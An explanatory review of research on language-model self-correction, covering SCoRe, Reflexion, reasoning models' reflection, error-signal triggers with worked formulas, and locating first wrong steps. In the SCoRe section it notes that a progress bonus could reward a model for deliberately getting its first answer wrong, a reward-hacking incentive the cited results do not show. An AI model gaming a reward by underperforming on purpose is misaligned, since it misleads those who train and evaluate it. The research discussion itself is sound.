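Their method, SCoRe, discourages this in two stages:

1. The first stage rewards only the second attempt. A penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written, so the model has to improve its score by revising.
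2. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress, α(r₂ − r₁). Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1.

The bonus is α for correcting a wrong answer, −α for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and zero otherwise. The answer key is needed only during training. After training, the model receives the same request to look for a possible error whether its first answer is right or wrong.

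The bonus could encourage a model to get its first answer wrong on purpose. Two right answers get a total reward of 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one gets 1 + α, which is higher when α is above 1. The results on MATH500 show no sign of this behaviour, since first attempts were right 60.0% of the time both with and without the bonus.

In the table, "repaired" and "spoiled" are shares of all problems. Self-Refine only prompts the model, while Pair-SFT fine-tunes it on wrong answers paired with right ones. The programming results are for a different model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

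| Test | Method | First attempt | Second attempt | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| | Self-Refine | 52.8% | 51.8% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| | Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| | SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval | Original model | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| | Self-Refine | 53.7% | 52.5% | 9.8% | 11.0% |
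| | Pair-SFT | 56.1% | 54.3% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| | SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

Kumar and colleagues highlight a 15.6-point improvement on MATH500, where the change in score between attempts went from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Of this improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The original model's loss was also unusually large with that prompt; with Self-Refine's prompts, it lost only one point.

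A better test of whether the second attempt is worthwhile is to compare it with a model trained only to get its first answer right. That model scored 61.8% on MATH500, and SCoRe's second attempt scored 64.4%. The difference is 13 problems, and SCoRe writes two solutions to get it. This comparison doesn't show whether another independent answer would have been a better use of the computation. On HumanEval, most of the improvement came from fixing more wrong answers, so the method taught the model to do more than leave correct answers alone.

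SCoRe is good evidence that a model can learn to benefit from a second look with no error signal at the time of use. However, Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one revision, and they expect that further rounds might help less.

### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models check and revise their work as they write their chain of thought, so a developer no longer has to ask for a review, and a separate review has less left to correct. Tie and colleagues found that added correction methods generally brought reasoning models only small gains and took much longer. DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model because its training drew on DeepSeek-R1, stayed close to its original score on most tests, although the smaller QwQ-32B improved on most of them.

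Stronger models may also leave mistakes that are harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a more accurate DeepSeek model. The paper's proposed explanation, the "error depth hypothesis", is that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. If so, a low correction rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is bad at reviewing its answers.

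Kang and colleagues found that over 90% of reflections confirm the existing answer, and generally under 2% turn a wrong answer into a right one. This suggests that built-in reflection usually isn't what makes reasoning models accurate.

### Finding the first answer

These figures depend on finding every place where a model reaches an answer. Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 responses from each of the eight models and split each response into lines. Another language model identified what the problem asked for and marked every line that gave it or left only a trivial last step. For example, if the problem asks for m + n, a line that gives both m and n counts. A separate program compared the answers with the key, so the model that marked the lines did not have to solve the problem or judge the answers.

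People who checked 100 responses accepted 94% of the 426 answers the method found. Changing the extracting model or its instructions had little effect on where the first answer was found. The method is therefore reliable enough for the main finding, but a rate below 2% is only approximate, because it is small compared with the 6% extraction error.

The rate of repair is low partly because reflection can't repair an answer that is already right. The final effect on accuracy is easier to interpret. Reflection after the first answer raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

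The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. On easy problems, they reached a first answer sooner and then kept checking. When Kang and colleagues made Qwen3-8B stop at its first detected answer, it used 49.4% fewer tokens on MATH500 but only 23.2% fewer on the harder AIME 2025.

Stopping the model at its first answer lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on MATH500 and 5.8 points on AIME 2025. Reflection therefore helped most on AIME 2025, where the model reflected least. Some of the loss may come from the detector stopping the model too soon. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict from the problem alone whether further reflection might help, and let the model give up to three answers when the classifier predicted that it might. Across the five tests, this reduced token use by 24.5% and accuracy by 2.9 points, compared with 29.9% and 3.8 points when the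 model always stopped at its first answer.

Reflection may be more useful before the first answer, which the findings above don't cover. *FoE* sorts reasoning models' responses to their errors into true corrections, fake corrections and refusals to correct. Within the first solution, 67.1% of responses were true corrections and 32.4% were fake. In later solutions, 64.2% were fake and 31.1% were refusals, leaving fewer than 5% as true corrections. The two studies found similar results after a first solution, but *FoE* suggests that models fix many mistakes before reaching one.

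### Why training on reflection still helps

Training on long, reflective solutions improves models, even though reflection after the first answer does little. To find out why, Kang and colleagues took correct solutions in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They cut each solution after its first answer, after its second, and so on up to its sixth, and had the model that wrote it complete each shortened version. This gave six training sets with different amounts of reflection. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the most reflective one contained 3,405 problems and the least reflective 6,754.

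A Llama model and a Qwen model were fine-tuned on each set. Models trained on the most reflective set were 4.05 points more accurate on average than those trained on the least reflective. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and reflection after the first answer for only 0.3. But the extra reflection lengthened each response by an average of 5,636 tokens.

Kang and colleagues suspect that reflective solutions make a model better at solving new problems by showing it several ways to solve the same problem. A model can therefore learn from these solutions without learning to reflect well.

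In their other experiment, the researchers varied the share of training solutions containing a real repair from none to all. After a wrong answer, the chance that the trained model's next answer was right stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no upward trend as the share increased. This largely answers the objection that the training solutions discussed above could hardly teach correction because they mostly repeated a right answer.

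Kang and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the contribution of later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

Both experiments used training that did not specifically reward good reflection. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) presents a method that first trains a model on its own critiques, selected using the correct answers, and then rewards effective reflection through reinforcement learning. The paper reports better accuracy and self-correction, consistent with SCoRe's results. However, models with 1.5 billion parameters gained little, and the paper warns that a trained model may become too cautious and try to correct valid steps.

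### Spontaneous and prompted changes of mind

Kang and colleagues studied reflection that models start on their own, while Huang and colleagues studied reflection that models are asked to do. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured the two separately in the same models. They trained small Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning and collected over a million responses to mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a grid to free one of them.

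GPT-4o then labelled the responses in which the model switched strategies partway through, a much narrower category than reflection in general. Only 6.31% of responses qualified. In the smallest model, responses with such a switch were correct 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for the rest.

That comparison greatly exaggerates the problem. About 83% of the shifts were in Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved whether or not it changed strategy. The mathematics results are more informative. In mathematics, 14.4% of responses with a shift were right, compared with 32.7% of those without. After the researchers accounted for differences between problems, a shift was still associated with an 8-percentage-point lower chance of a right answer. In crosswords, responses with a shift were right more often, but the adjusted difference was not statistically significant.

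Even the result for mathematics doesn't show that changing strategy does harm, because a model may change strategy when its first approach is failing and its accuracy would be low anyway. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro describe the shifts as symptoms of unstable reasoning. Their data do count against the popular idea that reinforcement learning gives models helpful "Aha!" moments, since shifts did not become more frequent or more beneficial during training.

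They also tested DeepSeek-R1, but these results are hard to use. The paper gives the share of its responses with a shift as at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another. DeepSeek-R1 also scored only about 54% on MATH500. Kang and colleagues note that the best models exceed 95% on this test, so the set-up probably didn't capture DeepSeek-R1's normal performance.

To test prompted reconsideration, the researchers ran every question a second time, whether or not the first answer was right, with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider" and asked for step-by-step thinking. Across 320,000 pairs of mathematics responses, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones. On crosswords, corrections barely outnumbered new errors, 5,380 to 5,004.

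Unconditional reflection raised accuracy in mathematics because the model started with more than twice as many wrong answers as right ones. The second pass corrected 23% of the wrong answers and changed 23% of the right answers to wrong ones. At the same rates, a model that started with 80% of its answers right would lose almost 14 percentage points.

The instruction to think step by step may also have contributed, since it can improve answers even when the model doesn't reconsider anything. The other wordings the researchers tried also asked the model to reconsider, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of asking it to do so. The experiment does show that a model's spontaneous changes of strategy are a poor predictor of how it will respond when software prompts it to think again.

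## When should waiting for an error signal pay off?

The benefit of waiting for an error signal instead of reflecting on every answer depends on the signal's mistakes and on how well the model reflects. In some cases, reflecting on every answer is more accurate.

### Counting repairs and spoiled answers

Reflecting on every answer changes accuracy by (1 − a)k − ah, which is the earlier formula for the net effect of reflection with ρ renamed k and δ renamed h. The accuracy of the first answers is a, the chance of correcting a wrong answer is k, and the chance of making a right answer wrong is h.

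Now add a trigger that fires on a share s of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones. If the model reflects only when the trigger fires, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)sk − afh.

Suppose a model gets 80% of its first answers right, and reflection repairs 20% of the wrong ones and spoils 10% of the right ones. The trigger fires on 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The table gives the expected results for 1,000 questions in this case and in a second case where reflection spoils only 1% of right answers.

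| When the model reflects | Answers reviewed | Repaired | Spoiled (h = 0.1) | Accuracy (h = 0.1) | Spoiled (h = 0.01) | Accuracy (h = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80.0% | 0 | 80.0% |
| Every time | 1,000 | 40 | 80 | 76.0% | 8 | 83.2% |
| When the trigger fires | 220 | 28 | 8 | 82.0% | 0.8 | 82.7% |
| On a random 22% of answers | 220 | 8.8 | 17.6 | 79.1% | 1.8 | 80.7% |
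| With a perfect trigger | 200 | 40 | 0 | 84.0% | 0 | 84.0% |

In the first case, reflecting on every answer lowers accuracy by four points, while reflecting only on the 22% of answers that set off the trigger raises it by two. Reflecting on a random 22% still lowers accuracy, so the trigger's gain depends on which answers it selects, not just on how many.

In the second case, reflecting every time does slightly better than the trigger. The trigger saves 78% of the reviews and costs half a percentage point of accuracy. In general, triggering is more accurate when the spoiled answers it avoids outnumber the repairs it misses:

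a(1 − f)h > (1 − a)(1 − s)k.

The trigger misses 12 repairs in both cases, but it avoids 72 spoiled answers in the first and only about seven in the second. If the other numbers stay the same, the two methods are equally accurate when h is about 1.7%.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) found that, among 29 open models, revising every answer sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. A second pass on every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K. Zhang also trained classifiers to predict from the first answer whether a second pass would help. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it always revised, but reached 86.0% when a classifier decided whether to revise. On a test of causal reasoning, always revising raised Qwen3-Coder-30B from 56.1% to 83.7%, and using the classifier eliminated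 that entire gain. Zhang calls the classifier results exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that every classifier was tested on questions it had not been trained on.

### How doubtful an answer has to be

The same reasoning applies to a single answer. If its probability of being wrong is m, reflection changes its chance of being right by mk − (1 − m)h. That is positive when

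m > h/(k + h).

*When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule and uses it to decide which answers to revise. In the worked example, the threshold is one in three. Of the 220 answers that set off the trigger, 64% are wrong, so reviewing them helps. Of the other 780, only 7.7% are wrong, so reviewing them would do more harm than good. When h falls to 0.01, the threshold drops to 4.8%, and the model should review those 780 answers as well. A useful trigger therefore has to separate answers above the threshold from those below it, but it doesn't have to prove that an answer is wrong.

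Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that for a whole set of questions, the rule becomes k > ha/(1 − a). When first answers are 75% accurate, reflecting every time raises accuracy only if k is more than three times h. At 95%, k must be more than 19 times h, and if h is above 5.3%, even repairing every wrong answer would not make up for the spoiled ones. GPT-4's first answers were about this accurate on GSM8K in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. Only nine were wrong, so its net loss of eight right answers after one review means that it spoiled between eight and 17. If k and h stay the same, a more accurate model has more to gain from a trigger.

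Guo and colleagues tested their rule on questions about company reports, using three models and three benchmarks. They counted the separate facts that each answer had to contain. An ordinary check-and-revise pass on every answer fixed 8.1% of the missing or incorrect facts and spoiled 6.7% of the correct ones. At those rates, revision fixes more facts than it spoils only when at least 45% of the facts in an answer are missing or wrong. Their system, Calibrated Answer Repair, fixed 14.6% and spoiled 2.1%.

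The rule alone doesn't explain this result. The system also points the model to the relevant evidence and restricts what it may change, and these features mattered most when the researchers removed parts of the system in two settings. The trigger didn't save computation either. The system ran a diagnostic call on every draft and a repair call on 54.1% of them, using 56% more tokens after the draft than the ordinary pass did.

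### What happens when reflection repeats

If k and h stay constant, repeated reflection moves accuracy towards k/(k + h), wherever it starts. In the first worked example, accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, then to 73.2% and 71.2%, and approaches 67%. A model that started at 40% would rise towards the same limit. When accuracy is above the limit, each round spoils more answers than it repairs, and the reverse happens below it. The limit equals one minus the threshold for a single answer.

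Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the whole path. With L = k/(k + h), accuracy after t rounds is

L − (1 − k − h)ᵗ(L − a).

They tested the formula on eight models and eight datasets. In each round, they asked the question again and showed the model only its latest answer. They estimated k and h from a single round, and the predicted curves closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds. They also set Llama-3-8B's starting accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, and its accuracy converged to the same level each time. The formula may fit less well when a model sees all its earlier attempts, since seeing them could change k and h from one round to the next.

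With a perfect trigger, h no longer matters and the limit is 100%. Accuracy in the example would rise from 84% after one round to 87.2% after two and 89.8% after three. But reaching the 100% limit requires every wrong answer to have some chance of repair. Suppose k is 0.4 for half of the wrong answers and zero for the rest. The average is still 0.2 and the first round still gives 84%, but accuracy can never pass 90%.

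An imperfect trigger will also often miss the same errors from one round to the next. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses a related case, in which a system accepts an answer only after it passes several checks by the same kind of verifier. Another check helps only if the surviving right answers pass it more often than the surviving wrong ones. In one of the paper's examples, the verifier at first accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, but the wrong answers that survive are increasingly those it reliably accepts. Under the paper's assumptions, the sixth check would accept about 78% of the remaining wrong answers and 76% of the remaining right ones, so it would do harm.

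### Signals that change the reflection itself

In the formulas, a trigger only determines when the model reflects. A real error signal can also give the model information, which changes k. If the trigger in the first example also provided information that raised k from 0.2 to 0.5, accuracy would reach 86.2%, higher than with a perfect trigger that provided no information.

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example. Its software checks the chemical facts that a model states against reference databases. If a fact is wrong, the software gives the model the correct value and asks it to answer again. This cut the error rate for molecular formulas from 22% to about 4%. The software caught 82% of the errors (s = 0.82), and the model fixed 97% of those (k = 0.97). With these values, the trigger formula gives an error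 rate of 4.5%, ignoring spoiled answers. The researchers measured all these rates in the same runs, so the agreement confirms that the arithmetic is consistent but doesn't test whether the formula can predict new results.

The correct value made most of the difference to repair. For formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), the database check caught only 19% of errors. Polat and colleagues added a second detector, which fired when repeated answers disagreed. The two together caught 94–95% of errors where the software could extract a value, but accuracy did not improve. The second detector couldn't provide the correct value, and only 46% of the answers it sent back came out right. It also raised many false alarms, firing on 94% of one model's correct values. (A model that receives the correct value mainly has to copy it, so the high repair rates with the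 database say little about its ability to reflect.)

Even a bare report of failure is informative. When Tao and colleagues told five models only that their answer to a four-option question was wrong, accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than when the models reflected without being told. Part of the gain came from identifying which answers to revise, but the message also ruled out one option, which raises the chance of guessing correctly from one in four to one in three.

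Extra information can make reflection worse too. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, models received hints about where their error was, based on their own attempts to locate it. With these hints, GPT-3.5 repaired 15.5% of its errors, down from 26.8%, and a Claude model repaired 12.8%, down from 29.1%. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 when it saw only the task and the program, and 100 when it also received material written by another model.

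The formulas also assume that k and h are the same for flagged answers as for the rest. A trigger that mostly catches mistakes on hard questions may find errors that the model can't fix. If k were only 0.05 for the flagged answers in the first example, the trigger would lower accuracy slightly, to 79.9%, even though it would still catch 70% of the errors. Reitich found that both rates varied with the number of nested operations in arithmetic problems. When all the problems in a test set had the same level of nesting, predictions based on average rates missed the final accuracy by an average of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for predictions based on separate rates for each level.

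### Finding the first wrong step

An error signal may show that an answer is wrong without showing where the error is. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, argue that knowing the location can determine whether repeated attempts succeed. A problem with 20 steps and two options at each step has about a million possible solutions. Learning that the first step is wrong rules out half of them, whereas learning only that a complete solution is wrong rules out just that one.

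In their theory, a model makes one attempt after another and keeps the failed ones in its context. After each failure, it marks one step as wrong, which multiplies that step's relative likelihood by e^(−η) in later attempts. Let n be the number of steps and W the maximum number of options at each. Once the same mistake has occurred m times, the model has at least a probability p of marking the first wrong step. The number of attempts it needs then grows roughly as

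nWm + (nW/pη) log(1/γ),

plus a term for the desired certainty of success. Here γ is a lower limit on the model's chance of choosing a correct next step when everything before it is right. Independent attempts can be far less efficient. If each of the 20 steps has a 50% chance of being right, only about one attempt in a million succeeds, and every further step halves the chance.

The advantage disappears if reflection finds only late errors. When it marks mistakes only in the second half of an n-step solution, the chance of a correct first step can stay the same for 2^(n/2) attempts, which is about 1,000 for 20 steps and a million for 40. False alarms do less harm. If reflection wrongly marks each correct step up to d times, the required number of attempts grows in proportion to d, whereas it grows exponentially with the delay in finding an error. In this theory, a detector that finds errors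 early but sometimes raises false alarms can be more useful than one that raises fewer false alarms but finds errors late.

Wolf and colleagues tested whether a small model, Qwen3-4B, could find the first wrong step in a calculation. They inserted one error into a chain of arithmetic or a worked equation and asked the model to locate it. The model often chose the exact step and sometimes a later one. This supports the assumption for simple calculations, but the model did not have to decide whether there was an error, and a wrong approach to a hard problem may be much harder to locate than a wrong sum. They also simulated searches with early and late error reports and found the predicted difference in efficiency. The simulation used the theory's own rules, so it tests the mathematics but not how language models behave.

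Real models also break the theory's assumption that they don't resume from a step they have already rejected. Wolf and colleagues examined failed solutions to AIME 2025 problems by three distilled DeepSeek models. When the models always chose the most likely token, 83% of the smallest model's failures and 44% of the largest's included a loop back to a rejected step. Sampling more randomly reduced these shares to 48% and 28%.

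The theory also leaves out the possibility that a model finds the right answer and then changes it to a wrong one. This could happen when there is no reliable way to recognise a correct solution, but in the theory the search ends as soon as the model produces one.

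## Does reflection work better after a real failure signal?

Reflection usually works better after a real failure signal, though the benefit depends on how reliable the signal is and how much information it gives about the mistake. In a small 2023 programming experiment, reflection raised a model's score when the model had test results and lowered it when the model had none. Later experiments with agents (models that carry out a task through a series of actions) found smaller benefits. Some models repeated a mistake even after receiving a failure signal. Waiting for a failure before reflecting is also a poor rule when the failed action is irreversible.

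### How Reflexion works

Shinn and colleagues designed Reflexion as a loop:

1. The model attempts the task.
2. An evaluator, which can be a simple program or another call to a model, decides whether the attempt succeeded.
3. If it failed, the model reads the attempt and the evaluator's result and writes a diagnosis of what went wrong and what to do differently.
4. The software stores the diagnosis and starts a new attempt, with the last one to three diagnoses in the prompt.

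The model's parameters don't change, so anything it learns from a failure has to be in the stored text.

One of the tests was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In one task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up a mug from the first desk, walked to the second desk and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. After failing, it wrote that the lamp was on the first desk and that it should have looked for the lamp first, and its next attempt succeeded.

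ALFWorld signals only that a task is complete, so the researchers needed a rule for when to give up on an attempt. The Reflexion agent stopped and reflected if it kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or if it had taken more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds it completed 130 of the 134 tasks. In the comparison version, the same rule ended each attempt, but the agent started again without reflecting. That version stopped improving after six or seven rounds and finished 22 percentage points behind. Both versions restarted on the same signal, so the comparison is good evidence that the written reflections helped, but it can't show what the signal contributed.

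On HotpotQA, the signal came from the answer key, so the overall gain has the same weakness as Huang and colleagues' oracle condition. One comparison within that test is fairer because every version retried the same failed questions. Retrying without a record of the failure solved none of them. Putting the last failed attempt in the prompt helped, and adding a written diagnosis raised accuracy by another eight points.

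A failure signal does little for a model that can't work out what to change. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the researchers stopped running Reflexion after four rounds because the agent wasn't improving and its diagnoses weren't useful. StarChat-beta, a small open model, solved 26% of the HumanEval programming tasks both with and without Reflexion.

### Tests and reflection, separately and together

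For programming tasks, the model first writes up to six tests and then revises its program until the program passes them or the attempts run out. Shinn and colleagues took this procedure apart on 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems, translated into the language Rust. GPT-4 solved the following shares:

| | No written reflection | Written reflection |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 60% | 52% |
| Tests | 60% | 68% |

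This is close to a direct comparison of unconditional and triggered reflection. The model could stop revising when the tests passed, but without tests it couldn't tell when a program was finished. It therefore had to keep revising in every round, and Shinn and colleagues found that it made harmful edits. Tests alone didn't help either. The model saw which tests had failed, but without a written diagnosis its changes often didn't address the errors.

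With 50 problems, each eight-point difference is four programs and could be due to chance. The difference between reflecting with and without tests is eight programs, which is more convincing but still needs replication. Tie and colleagues found low scores for Reflexion without tools, which provides some support.

The experiment also can't separate the timing of the reflection from the information in the error messages, which are unusually detailed in Rust.

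### False alarms from the model's own tests

The model's tests can fail a right program as well as pass a wrong one. Shinn and colleagues measured both on four sets of problems, where MBPP is a second collection of short programming tasks:

| Problems | GPT-4, one attempt | Reflexion | Wrong programs among those that passed | Right programs among those that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1.4% | 40% |
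| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16.3% | 59% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% | 51% |

The best-known result is Reflexion's 91.0% on HumanEval in Python. Reflexion had several attempts at each problem and GPT-4, which it was compared with, had only one, so the result doesn't show that reflecting works better than writing more programs from scratch.

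On MBPP in Python, Reflexion scored lower than a single attempt. Shinn and colleagues attribute this to wrong programs that passed the tests, since the loop stops as soon as a program passes. That can't be the whole explanation, because the software submits a wrong first program unchanged if it passes. The model then loses a chance to repair it, but this can't bring the score below that of the first attempts. Unless Reflexion's first attempts were already worse than those in the single-attempt condition, the model must have replaced right programs with wrong ones. It had many opportunities to do so, because 59% of the programs that failed the tests were right.

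If 41% of the rejected programs are wrong, the previous section's rule for single answers implies that revision helps on average only when the chance of spoiling a right program is less than about 0.7 times the chance of repairing a wrong one. On HumanEval in Python, where 60% of the rejected programs were wrong, the limit was 1.5 times. Reflexion still gained 4.5 points on MBPP in Rust, even though half of the rejections there were mistaken. Shinn and colleagues point out that a model may recognise that a test is wrong and keep its program.

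### Finding the error and fixing it

A failure signal can show that an answer is wrong, and may also show where the error is and what kind of error it is. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested whether models lacked the error's location or the ability to use it.

The researchers collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the five, people without special training marked the first wrong step and agreed almost perfectly with one another. A program did most of the marking for the fifth, which involves matching brackets. The researchers then asked five models to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, scoring 52.9% when it answered yes or no for each step in turn.

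When the models reasoned about every step before judging it, they became much worse at recognising solutions that contained no mistake. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every extra judgement is another chance to flag a mistake that isn't there.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the model the location of the mistake and had it backtrack. Accuracy improved on all five kinds of puzzle, and few right answers became wrong. The model could therefore fix many errors that it couldn't find. But it also learned from a marked location that there was an error, and from an unmarked solution that it should leave the answer alone, so the experiment shows the combined value of knowing whether there is an error and where it is. The researchers also chose the puzzles because their errors are unambiguous, and an error that reflects missing knowledge may be hard to fix even with its location marked.

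The failure signal can come from a trained classifier instead of an answer key. Tyen and colleagues trained a small classifier to find mistakes, then tested it on a kind of puzzle that wasn't in its training data. It found mistakes better than a prompted large model did.

Newer models are much better at finding errors on their own. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) repeated the first experiment with reasoning models. The table compares two of them with GPT-4's best overall result from 2023 and with a version of Qwen3 that doesn't write a long chain of thought.

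| Puzzle | GPT-4 (2023) | Qwen3-30B, ordinary | Qwen3-30B, reasoning | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 44.3% | 2.8% | 50.8% | 64.3% |
| Tracking objects | 65.3% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 92.0% |
| Logical deduction | 67.7% | 57.2% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 42.7% | 76.0% | 76.4% | 91.0% |
| Matching brackets | 44.3% | 15.2% | 38.1% | 88.7% |
| Average | 52.9% | 46.8% | 65.2% | 83.7% |

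OpenAI's o3 found the exact step in more than 80% of cases. Results from the two Qwen3 models suggest that reasoning training accounts for some of the progress, but the training helped mostly on word sorting, logical deduction and brackets. A 70-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged only 51%.

von Recum and colleagues also planted errors and irrelevant text in the reasoning of nine open models, which then continued from that point. They used only problems that every model had already solved. In most cases the models still reached the right answer in at least five of eight attempts, with no signal that anything was wrong. Recovering from misleading or irrelevant text could make the reasoning more than three times as long. When a model is capable of solving a problem, then, an outside signal may save more computation than accuracy. This applies less to problems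 it can't reliably solve.

### Why the diagnosis matters

Fixing an answer is easier than avoiding the same mistake on a new task. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied the harder problem in *BenchTrace*, using 1,821 recorded attempts at six tasks, including text adventure games, web shopping and travel planning. AI models marked the most important failures in each recording, and a human expert settled their disagreements.

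The researchers first asked Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 whether each recording contained a failure, where it occurred and what caused it. Both models correctly judged whether there was a failure around 94% of the time. But they answered all three questions correctly for fewer than 30% of the recordings, mostly because they got the cause wrong.

The next experiment tested whether agents could use what they had learned. An agent first processed a recording that contained a particular kind of failure, sometimes followed by several recordings without it. The agent then took over another attempt just before a similar failure would have happened. The table shows how often agents avoided that failure when the mistake was confined to a single step. Each row includes only cases that also met the conditions in the rows above.

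| What the model got right about the earlier failure | Cases | Avoided the later failure | Avoided it in all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| That there was a failure | 3,302 | 38.5% | 25.0% |
| Where it happened | 745 | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| What had gone wrong | 363 | 48.5% | 37.3% |

The first difference is not statistically significant, and the models overlooked too few failures for the experiment to show whether noticing one matters. More surprisingly, the second row shows that agents that had found the right place were less likely to avoid the mistake later. The figures imply that in the 382 cases where the model found the place but got the cause wrong, agents avoided the later failure only about 21% of the time. Huang, Cheng and colleagues suggest that a location without a correct diagnosis gives the agent nothing to act on and may mislead it.

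This doesn't contradict the results of Tyen and colleagues. Their models went back to the same step of the same problem, so they could use the error's location to decide what to redo. An agent in a new situation can't use an old step number and needs a lesson that still applies. However, the *BenchTrace* result is a correlation. Some failures may be easier both to diagnose and to avoid, which would produce the same pattern even if the diagnosis had no effect.

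Reflexion also looks less effective in *BenchTrace* than in the original experiments. Averaged over the six tasks, Qwen3-32B avoided the target failure 36.7% of the time with Reflexion and 35.4% with no memory of earlier attempts. EvoTest, which also rewrites the agent's instructions, did best at 41.2%. In one of the text-game tests, agents using lessons from a different game scored lower than the agent with no memory. Agents also avoided fewer failures when nine unrelated recordings came between the lesson and the test. Reflexion's success on ALFWorld came from repeated attempts at the same task, where a note such as "the lamp is on the first desk" stays true.

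### A second attempt that fails in the same way

In some experiments, models that learn their attempt failed improve little more than models that just try again. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people look past an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many answer ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

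In half of the sessions, the models had to invent four new questions of this kind. In the other half, they had to find four existing trick questions that weren't in a published version of the test. Three language models judged the questions, and a question failed if any judge found that it broke a rule.

The models reconsidered only the questions that had failed, so this was triggered reflection. They had to explain each failure and write advice for themselves before trying again. The paper doesn't say whether they were told which rule each question had broken.

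At the first attempt, 23.0% of the questions were valid, and after the second the figure was 44.1%. That looks like a large gain, but it means that only about 27% of the failed questions had a valid replacement, little better than the success rate of the first attempt. The two halves of the experiment differed:

| Task | Valid at the first attempt | Failed questions replaced with a valid one | Valid after both |
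|---|---|---|---|
| Invent questions | 17.2% | 13% | 28.1% |
| Find existing questions | 28.9% | 44% | 60.2% |

The models did slightly worse on the second attempt than on the first when inventing questions. Some of that drop is expected, because more of the second attempts came from models and sessions that had already done badly. The models did clearly better the second time when searching for existing questions, so the failure signal and reflection may have helped there.

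In another condition, the models replaced the failed questions without any written advice. This worked about as well as giving the models keywords or step-by-step instructions that they had written themselves. A written explanation of the failure did best on average, but for six of the eight models it had no statistically significant advantage over the other conditions. Reasoning models gained no more than the other models.

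When a second attempt also failed, it failed for the same reason 85.4% of the time, about 11 percentage points more often than chance predicts. Weatherhead and colleagues take the 85.4%, the study's most quoted figure, as evidence that the models weren't really monitoring their work. But a few kinds of failure accounted for most of the total, so repeats would be common even if the reasons were unrelated. The researchers calculated that chance alone would produce a rate of 74.7%.

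One example suggests that the feedback needed to explain the failure. OpenAI's o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads after wrongly reasoning that it wasn't part of the test. After the failure, it defended the choice and submitted the same riddle again. The model was told only that it had failed, so it had to guess why. A message saying that the riddle appeared in a published version would have directly contradicted its false belief.

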